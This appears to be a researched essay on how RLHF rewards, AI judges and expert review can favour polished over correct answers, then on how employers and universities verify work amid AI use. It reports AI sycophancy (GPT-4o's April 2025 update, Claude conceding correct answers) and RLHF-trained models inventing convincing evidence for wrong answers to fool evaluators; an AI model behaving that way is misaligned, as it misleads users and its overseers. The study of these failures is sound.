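In the first row, each trait adds 0.29 to the reward, so only a third of the gain comes from quality. A developer who watched only the reward would see an improvement three times as large as the real one. When length stops earning a reward, quality rises to 0.35, but confidence rises more, to 0.71. Users are worse off after this correction if a unit of unjustified confidence does more than half as much harm as a unit of quality does good.

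### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained small Llama models on three sets of comparisons between answers. The first contained people's ratings of answers to general questions, and the second used votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange. The third contained conversations in which a model had written one answer from a prompt for good replies and the other from a prompt for bad ones.

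The researchers separated the effect of length from everything else by grouping answers of similar length and checking how much the reward had risen within each group. They measured length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
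| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For general questions, raters chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet length accounted for almost all of the gain in reward. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models made low-confidence predictions for most comparisons, and that their high-confidence predictions mostly favored the longer answer, including when raters had chosen the shorter one. Answers to technical questions were already close to the maximum length, which may be why their reward had to rise in other ways.

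The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. On general questions, AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary RLHF. The judges' possible bias toward length can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original model produced even longer text, which the judges rated no better than the model's usual answers. Training for length apparently also made the answers more descriptive.

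These models are now old, and developers have since tried to remove the bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then at the top of a standard ranking. Each school math problem in the test had a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a correct answer almost three times as long. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was long. Several newer ones picked it less often when it was long, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

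All five reward models still tended to score a wrong answer higher when it was direct than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding those words to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores rewards a model for hiding uncertainty, even when readers most need to know about it.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a model to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as by agreeing with a user's mistake. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user asked "Are you sure?" after a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants also praised an argument more if the user said they liked it.

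To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's training data by 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. They estimated how each feature affected raters' choices. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive. Raters also favored truthful answers.

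Another test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was unusually difficult because the workers couldn't look anything up and the agreeing answers were the best of 4,096 attempts.

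Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-N selection with the same reward model reduced others. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human ratings can't be the only cause.

Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixed results. They took many questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 responses to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring response from a larger set (best-of-N selection) made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of questions.

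Agreeing with the user is also often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three sets of human comparisons and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena's and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries. Much of this gap came from cases in which the user was right.

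The datasets differed most when the user was wrong. For mistaken claims about morals or relationships, raters favored agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and disfavored it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Arena's voters choose the answer they like, while Community Alignment's developers built it to study people's values. A bias toward agreement may therefore depend a lot on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

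Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models for sycophancy caused by personalization. Placing a description of the user just before the question raised the rate of unjustified agreement by about seven percentage points. Some of the sycophancy in a finished product may therefore come from user information given to the model, and better ratings would not necessarily remove that part.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

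On April 25, 2025, OpenAI completed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings.

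OpenAI's tests before the launch mostly looked good. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but none specifically reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's launch process didn't include a test for it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

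By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let testers' concerns block a release even when the quantitative results looked good.

The trial with users could not independently check the new reward, because both relied on what users liked. An update that pleases people too much should do well in such a trial. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's first statement, in which it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A user who rates an answer straight away may not yet know whether the advice was good.

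Shapira and colleagues suspect that this bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answer, because that person may share the mistaken belief in the request, while an independent rater may not. They have not tested this, but if they are right, users' ratings would be riskier to train on than those of paid raters.

### Correcting the reward

Developers can try to remove a bias before training the reward model, inside the reward model, or when they use its scores. Singhal and colleagues balanced their data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On technical questions, this produced shorter answers that AI judges preferred to those from ordinary RLHF. On general questions, however, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, apparently because it learned little once length no longer predicted which answer won.

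The most direct correction is a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × length

A larger λ penalizes each extra word more. It is hard to choose a value that discourages padding without discouraging useful detail. When Singhal and colleagues tried a version of this penalty, training failed to raise the reward in two of their three settings.

Others try to separate style from content. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) trained one scorer to capture the effect of length and another to judge the rest of the answer. On one model, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.39 to 0.24, but on another it fell only from 0.26 to 0.24. The two are hard to separate because longer answers often contain more useful content.

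Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal calculations. They compared its internal activity on long and concise correct answers, found the pattern that distinguished them, and removed it before the model produced a score. This reduced the biases about length and expressions of doubt with little loss of accuracy. It worked less well for sycophancy, which does not seem to correspond to a single simple pattern.

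To counter sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with a false claim by just enough that training doesn't make them more common. In the earlier example, the same rule would subtract 0.24 from the long answer's reward. The sycophancy correction requires a program that can reliably recognize agreement with a false claim, and training may produce answers that it misses.

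A correction that removes the bias it targets can still cause problems elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with length penalties of different strengths, repeating each training run four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
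| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Chance that a correct answer came with more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate. RLHF without the penalty had changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so RLHF alone did not cause the change. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedging, and that reward models already score direct answers higher. Training then made the answers more confident instead of longer, as in the made-up example.

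Unlike in that example, accuracy fell. The example assumes that training can change each trait separately, but shortening a real answer may also remove the reasoning that would have made it correct, so redirected pressure may explain only part of the drop in accuracy. The rise in stated confidence was also small, and neither accuracy on multiple-choice questions nor sycophancy clearly changed. The result shows that a successful length correction can make answers worse, but one small model isn't enough to tell how often this happens in commercial training.

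Developers could easily miss such a failure. They often check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers, but training with it leads the AI model to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from the fixed collection can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias or damaged quality. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to make that distinction. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train an AI model or select its answers, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and accuracy of the resulting answers.

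They also rechecked a published method that adjusts rewards for length. Across all the answers in one test, it cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a model chooses among answers to the same question, and when comparing those answers, the four newest reward models favored shorter ones after the adjustment. For three of them, this new bias was larger than their original one.

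### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

The most worrying possibility is that training makes wrong answers harder to recognize. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

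Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers for the passages and 10 students with programming experience for the code. The readers had three minutes per question, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would normally take roughly 15 minutes to read. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

For the passages, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgments of similar arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests, because the students usually wrote only a few simple tests.

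| Task and source of the reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 41% → 48% | 47% → 70% |
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 43% → 59% | 41% → 65% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31% → 46% | 30% → 48% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent, and the evidence it invented became more convincing. Its wrong programs became harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The readers used their full three minutes and the students spent slightly longer on the programs than before, so the evaluators weren't putting in less effort.

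However, the passage experiments had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that the reward model never saw the passage. The model in training saw only the beginning, which lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of the questions, so it could hardly learn to answer them correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound correct.

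Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, this time giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the passage. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retest the other two cases.

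*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers. They argue that withholding the passage was realistic, because people with little time can't check a long document either, and point out that training software often cuts off long texts. But their original paper presented the setup as standard practice without mentioning either limitation, so its figures are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

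The programming result is somewhat stronger. The software cut off about a third of the programming problem descriptions too, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

### When training on ratings works

RLHF became popular because it made models much more useful. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which it improved the quality of answers as rated by human evaluators. This is limited evidence, since the evaluators may share the biases of the raters used in training. But in the repeated passage experiment, correctness rose from 49% to 72%, even though the reward came from ordinary people's votes on unrelated questions. Wen and colleagues also found that rewarding correctness directly improved it, and that the resulting model misled evaluators far less often.

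The results of training depend mainly on whether the person or model giving the reward can check the answer. A rater can easily see whether a model followed an instruction to write three sentences, so training on that judgment should teach the model to do it. If a rater can't tell whether a legal claim is true, training may reward the model for making the claim look true. The same raters can therefore improve a model on some requests and make it more misleading on others.

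Raters who can check an answer must also care about what they find. Many users of the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could probably tell that it was flattering them and still liked the answer. For personal advice, there may be no fact to look up, and the best answer may be one the user doesn't enjoy reading.

Whether raters can check an answer also depends on the conditions they work in. A rater who can't verify a claim about a 5,000-token passage in three minutes might do so easily given half an hour or a reference to the right paragraph.

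## Judging AI output with tests, AI judges and assisted experts

A rater with three minutes has to judge an answer largely by how it reads. Developers who want a more reliable judgment can run an automatic check, ask another AI model to judge, or give an expert more time and help. Bad work can get past each of these methods, for different reasons.

### Automatic checks

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For a function that adds sales tax, the input might be a price of $100 and a rate of 5%, and the expected result $105. Whether the function passes doesn't depend on how well its author explains it. Developers can likewise compare a math answer with an answer key, or run a formal proof through a program that verifies every step.

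But these checks cover only what someone specified. A grader using an answer key would accept "3.8 is greater than 3.11 because it has fewer digits", even though the reason is wrong. Formal proofs have a similar limit. If an engineer requires only that a sorting program return its items in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and a proof checker would accept a proof that it does. The engineer also needed to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

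METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how much tests miss in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. A model receives a real problem from an open-source project and writes a patch, which passes if it satisfies tests the model cannot see. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three such projects which of 296 patches by five AI models they would accept, without telling them who had written each one.

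The maintainers also reviewed human patches that the projects had already accepted, and they would have accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The gap was 18 points for one project and 43 for another.

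Some rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written. METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes successfully half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. The models could not revise their patches after feedback, though human contributors usually do. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for current models.

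A maintainer's approval doesn't prove quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 accepted bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor guide to code quality after the merge. It also cites a 2014 study of about 660,000 proposed changes, in which a contributor's ties to the project and its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did.

Tests can also reject good work. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the task never mentioned, so correct solutions fail, and others check so little that incomplete solutions pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the sound ones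 can account for at most 70 points of the top score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks.

A newer benchmark, FrontierCode, combines tests with criteria that maintainers write for each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, these cover matters like code style and the project's conventions. Cognition, which built the benchmark, reports in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the work takes 40 hours per task and that the false-positive rate is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. The criteria bring back some of the judgment that tests avoid, and Cognition acknowledges that such grading is subjective.

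### How AI judges work

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares work in place of a person. In pairwise judging, it reads a request and two answers and picks the better one. This works even when nobody can say exactly what a good answer must contain, but the chosen answer may still be wrong. In rubric scoring, the judge marks an answer against a list of criteria, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. This makes it clearer why an answer lost marks, but the rubric can leave out an important criterion.

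Early AI judges favored long answers. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare answers that a single small model had written to the same creative requests. GPT-4 read each pair in both orders, and the researchers counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer twice. When one answer was much longer, GPT-4 almost always chose it.

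The longer answers might have been better, so Saito and colleagues also compared GPT-4's choices with people's choices in Anthropic's training data. GPT-4 usually agreed with people when they preferred the longer answer, but agreed much less often when they preferred the shorter one.

### What sways newer judges

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026. They took pairs in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that shouldn't matter, and counted how many verdicts changed. Judges sometimes change their verdicts for no reason, so the researchers subtracted this background rate:

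excess = share of verdicts changed by the edit − share changed by sending the same prompt again

Swapping the order of the answers produced 21 and 37 excess verdicts per hundred for the two older judges, but at most 6 for the newer ones. The newer judges also showed no clear bias toward answers that most people supposedly preferred or that a famous model supposedly wrote.

Presentation still affected the 2026 judges. GPT-3.5 had favored padded answers, but the newer judges marked them down, and all five too often switched to the worse answer when the researchers padded the better one. Rewriting an answer in an emotional tone or adding a citation affected them at least as much as it had the older judges. The citations were invented, so distrusting them may have been sensible, and the emotional versions may also have been less clear.

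Some companies now sell cheaper AI judges that return a probability for each answer but no explanation. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight and found that they typically cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 language models. But the order of the answers biased all eight, and rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical judge's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

Recent results on whether AI judges favor longer answers appear to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found almost no correlation between verdicts and the difference in length (below 0.011 for every judge). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models rank eight answers to each of 620 questions from practicing doctors. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after accounting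 for which model wrote it.

Longer medical answers may contain more useful information, and the judges in that study were instructed to score completeness. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most judges favored longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Claude and GPT-4o marked down filler but still rewarded more complete answers, as a good judge should. Applying the same length correction to every judge would therefore make some judges' scores more accurate and others' less accurate. Lamparth and colleagues found that correcting for length in training can also shift a model toward overconfidence.

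### Preference for a familiar style

A judge may also favor answers written by the same model. Counting how often it picks its own answer is a poor test, because that answer may really be the best. Ansari and colleagues instead compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average, with first being best, and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the model's self-preference is one place.

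All eight judges favored their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. Qwen 3.8 27B favored its own by 0.32 places and GPT-5.6 Sol by 2.94. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also tended to rank that answer first, so its self-preference was only 0.97 places.

The judges had not been told which model wrote each answer. Naming the models reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. Dropping the scoring criteria also made little difference. Ansari and colleagues suggest that judges respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. Their comparison with doctors' judgments was still incomplete, so it is not yet clear which judges rank the answers most accurately.

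More precise criteria may reduce AI judges' bias toward their own answers, but they don't eliminate it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one small model overrated its own answers to health questions by nearly 11 points. The bias was lower for criteria that are easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style by having ten models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 sentences. The models then scored one another's selections. Two of the judges gave nearly everything similar scores. Among the other eight, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and how strict each judge was.

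This supports the idea that judges favor a familiar style, although choosing story ingredients is very different from answering a medical question. Chae and colleagues also found that labels alone could create a bias. Judges rated selections labeled as their own about 4.9 out of 7 and those labeled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of which model had made them. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible, but the style would still be visible. The same problem could arise when employers use a model to screen applications that it helped write.

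### Why agreement with people is not enough

Developers often check an AI judge by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. If polish sways the raters, this check can favor the worse judge. Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one polished answer and one plain one, and the polished answer is right in 50 pairs. The raters choose the polished answer in all 50 of those pairs and in 30 of the 50 where it is wrong.

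| Judge | Agrees with the raters | Chooses the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the polished answer | 80 | 50 |
| Always picks the right answer | 70 | 100 |

A developer who looked only at agreement would pick the judge that knows nothing about correctness.

Norman and colleagues found that AI judges can match human preferences about equally often but differ widely in how often they pick the correct answer. On a benchmark of human preferences, Llama 3.3 70B matched people's choices 84% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 85% of the time. On JudgeBench, where the better answer is the objectively correct one, Llama was right 66% of the time and Claude 96%.

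The researchers also warn that raw agreement includes lucky matches. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance)/(1 − agreement expected by chance)

An agreement rate of 85% on the preference benchmark reportedly corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. That correction probably explains only part of the gap, because kappa would still be 0.70 if judges and people agreed half the time by luck. The 85% also excludes comparisons that people called a tie, while the kappa apparently includes them.

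An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The small model Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when given the same pair of answers again, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, compared with half the time for an unbiased judge. A more useful check than consistency would include polished wrong answers and plain correct ones, with the correct choice established independently of the raters.

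### Experts with critiques and rubrics

An expert who would miss a mistake in a long answer may be able to confirm it once someone points it out. In a 2022 experiment at OpenAI, people who read AI-written critiques of summaries found about 50% more flaws in the summaries than people who didn't.

In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. People inserted some of the bugs, so the researchers knew in advance what those bugs were. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, with fewer false alarms. Other reviewers preferred these joint critiques to those of an unaided person more than 60% of the time, though polish could partly explain that preference.

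OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro also gave experts AI help. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and five software engineers reviewed each one. They formed their own opinion before reading an AI analysis, which should have made them less likely to just accept it. The engineers judged 249 tasks broken, compared with 200 in a separate review by AI agents and a researcher. The engineers were more likely to find problems, especially tests that covered too little. No comparison group of engineers worked without AI, so the audit can't show how much the analysis helped. The engineers also never saw the tasks that the filter had missed.

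A detailed rubric gives an expert specific things to check, but it can also penalize good work. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) scored 500 patches that projects had already accepted. Only 11.8% met every criterion in the rubrics, and 9.4% scored below half marks. Some of the patches that lost marks may have had real flaws, but the rubrics may also have demanded things the task didn't require, or the AI judge applying them may have made mistakes. It isn't possible to tell from the scores alone how common each problem was.

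### Debates between models

In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers and try to expose the weaknesses in each other's case. This could reduce the influence of polish, because both sides can write well and the judge also reads the objections to each case.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotes. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor the debate.

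Some of that gain came simply from learning what was in the story. A 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues, which used people as advisers, made a fairer comparison. Judges still accepted a wrong answer 16% of the time after a debate, compared with 26% after hearing from one adviser, who argued for a wrong answer in half the cases. Both studies used questions that quoting a text could help settle, but many disputes about business strategy or personal advice have no such text.

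### Comparing finished work

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in September 2025, asks experienced professionals to compare AI work with human work in their own occupation. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and require products like legal briefs, spreadsheets and slide presentations. The professionals see the request and the finished work without knowing who made the files, and say which they prefer. At the benchmark's release, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. Newer models have done better.

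Experts judging work for GDPval may consider style and appearance along with accuracy, because a client who pays for a presentation wants readable slides. The benchmark doesn't remove formatting or adjust for it. OpenAI found that Claude did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files more carefully, including how they looked, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. Part of that gain probably came from formatting, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better analysis.

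These graders should be harder to fool than ordinary raters because they are experts and spent more than an hour on each comparison on average. But they agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An AI judge that OpenAI trained for the same job agreed with them 66% of the time, so it could partly predict their preferences, but this doesn't show that it could find errors they had missed.

### Cost, coverage and polish

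| | Cost | Coverage | Resistance to polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | Very cheap to run, but good ones can take days to write | Only what someone specified | Very high |
| AI judges | About $0.30 to $7 per 1,000 short comparisons | Almost any written work | Uneven: better on order and padding, weaker on tone and familiar style |
| Assisted experts | Minutes to hours of skilled work per item | Broad, including quality that is hard to specify | Probably higher than for unaided raters, but few experiments measure it directly |

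At GDPval's pace, 1,000 expert comparisons would take more than 1,000 hours, so developers can't use experts for everything. They could run tests wherever a requirement is clear, use AI judges for most of the rest, and have experts examine a random sample that includes work the judges approved. If experts saw only flagged work, they would never find the polished mistakes that the judges had missed.

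## What employers and universities use instead of polished work

Developers can test an AI model on thousands of questions with known answers, but employers and teachers have far less time to judge each person. Most of what they use instead of polished work depends on something AI has not made easier, such as facing an examiner, having satisfied earlier employers, or giving up the chance to apply elsewhere.

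These alternatives usually take longer than reading a letter. The Institute of Student Employers, a British association for firms that hire graduates and apprentices, reported in October 2026 that its members were getting 141 applications per graduate job. Giving every applicant a half-hour interview would take about 70 hours per job. Employers therefore still need a quick way to decide whom to interview, and a polished application may be the only evidence they have.

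### Supervised interviews and exams

An in-person interview, a test-center exam or an oral exam shows what someone can do without hidden help. Better models don't weaken this evidence, because the examiner doesn't have to recognize AI writing.

Remote interviews are now weaker evidence of competence because a candidate can run software that listens to the questions and displays answers to read aloud. In ISE's *How are employers using AI in early careers recruitment?* (2025), 61% of employers reported undisclosed or unauthorized AI use in interviews, more than any other kind of misconduct.

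According to ISE, 92% of employers had suspected or confirmed misconduct by 2026, up from 78% two years earlier. The figure could be this high even if few candidates cheat. If 2.5% of candidates cheated, and each employer assessed 100 candidates and noticed every case, about 92% of employers would have at least one case to report. The share of employers who said they encountered cheating frequently is more informative, and it rose from 7% in 2024 to 15% in 2025.

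Estimates of how many candidates cheat vary widely. In a 2025 survey described by Prospects Luminate, a British careers site, one in ten students said they had used AI to complete online tests or during interviews. Fabric, which sells an AI interview platform, found signs of cheating by 38.5% of candidates in nearly 20,000 interviews, according to SHRM, an American association for personnel managers. Students have a reason to underreport cheating. Fabric benefits if employers worry about it, and may have counted some innocent behavior as cheating.

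Interviewers who rely on their own impressions can also make mistakes. A Manchester recruiter in Tech Times UK's *It's Like an Autocue* (2026) lists delays, filler phrases and unnatural language as signs that a candidate is using AI during the interview. But nervous candidates pause too, and those speaking a second language may sound stiff.

Suppose 10% of candidates secretly use AI, and an interviewer suspects 60% of them and 15% of the honest candidates. About 69% of the people suspected would be honest. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a survey in which 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had thought were AI. A recruiter who did this once counts the same as one who does it every week, so the figure doesn't show how many applicants were wrongly turned away.

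Some employers have weak countermeasures or none. In 2025, 30% of employers in the ISE survey had no way of dealing with misconduct, and 29% set time limits on tests. Time limits may help cheats, since a model answers in seconds and an honest candidate needs time to think. The share of employers that explain which uses of AI they allow rose from 55% in 2025 to 82% in 2026, which at least spares honest candidates from guessing.

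Meeting finalists in person is safer, and it costs less than meeting every candidate. It is hardest on people who live far away, care for children or have a disability that makes travel difficult. Employers can reduce the harm by paying for travel or using a supervised test center near the candidate.

Supervision shows who did the work, but the employer still has to set tasks that test the skills the job needs. A charming, confident candidate can impress an interviewer without being good at the job, just as confident writing can mislead a reader. Before AI, interviews with a fixed plan predicted job performance much better than unplanned ones, and there is little reason to think this has changed.

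Universities can use oral exams, which combine supervision with follow-up questions. A student who has memorized a model's explanation may fail when the examiner changes one assumption and asks what follows. Examining 200 students for 20 minutes each takes about 67 hours, as long as marking 200 essays at 20 minutes each. Fairness and consistency are harder problems than time, because students get different questions, those examined early can tell others what to expect, and some who know the subject speak badly under pressure.

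### Drafts, version histories and explanations

Teachers can also look at how a student produced the work. A word processor can record when each sentence was added, and a record of false starts and corrections over two weeks is better evidence that the student wrote the essay than the finished file alone. The record is less useful against determined cheaters than lazy ones, because a student can retype an AI-written essay over several evenings or use a program that imitates typing.

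Requiring a complete record of the writing process can make honest students look guilty, because some people write by hand first, paste in text from their notes or finish everything in one night. It also exposes students' worst drafts to inspection, which may discourage the rough, exploratory writing that helps people learn.

Asking students to explain their work is harder to get around. In the earlier example, where every student who didn't understand the topic used AI, an A on the essay left the teacher only 60% sure that the student understood the topic. Suppose the teacher also questions each student about their essay for ten minutes, and 90% of those who understand the topic answer well, compared with 20% of the others. A student with an A who answers well has an 87% chance of understanding the topic, and one who answers badly has a 16% chance.

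Those pass rates are assumptions. A student who studies the model's essay carefully might do well, but will have learned something by studying it.

The teacher doesn't have to question everyone. If a course has ten assignments and the teacher questions a random tenth of the class about each, a student has a 65% chance of being questioned at least once. For a class of 200, this takes about three hours per assignment. The questioning deters cheating only if a bad answer has consequences. A teacher who chose students by suspicion instead of at random would repeat the recruiters' mistakes.

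Employers can use the same method with take-home tests and portfolios. An applicant who wrote a program, or carefully directed a model to write it, should be able to say which alternatives they rejected and what would make the program fail. The method suits recent work best, because someone who did good work two years ago may have forgotten the details.

### Tests that allow AI

An employer who expects staff to use AI may prefer to allow it in the test, as Anthropic did when hiring performance engineers.

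Many employers accept some AI use, but often only in applications. In the 2025 ISE survey, 46% didn't object to it at some stages of hiring. Among those that permitted it, 61% allowed it for letters and CVs, and 41% for written questions on the application form. Letting candidates polish a letter with AI doesn't test whether they can use it well.

A better test might give every applicant for an accounting job the same AI model, the same set of accounts and a draft report in which the model has made three mistakes. The employer could count how many of the mistakes each applicant finds and how many new ones they introduce. If the draft deserves 80 points out of 100, an applicant whose final report deserves 90 has improved it, and one whose report deserves 75 has made it worse.

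Giving all candidates the same AI tools in a supervised test removes the advantage of paying for a better model. Candidates who have never used such tools would still do badly, even if they could learn them in a week. The employer also has to replace the test when new models get too good at it, as Anthropic did.

There seem to be no published figures on how well scores from such tests predict job performance. Because the tests resemble the job, they may well predict performance about as accurately as older work samples did. This is a guess, so employers who use these tests should compare the scores with managers' ratings a year later.

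### Reputation, references and work trials

A good track record is hard to fake because the applicant had to satisfy other people to earn it. Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores when tailored letters lost their value. References are also easy to get, but Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review reported a validity of only 0.26 for reference checks, and a referee can now have AI write a warm letter in seconds. Employers can phone the referee instead and ask specific questions about what the applicant did, though the referee may still want to be kind.

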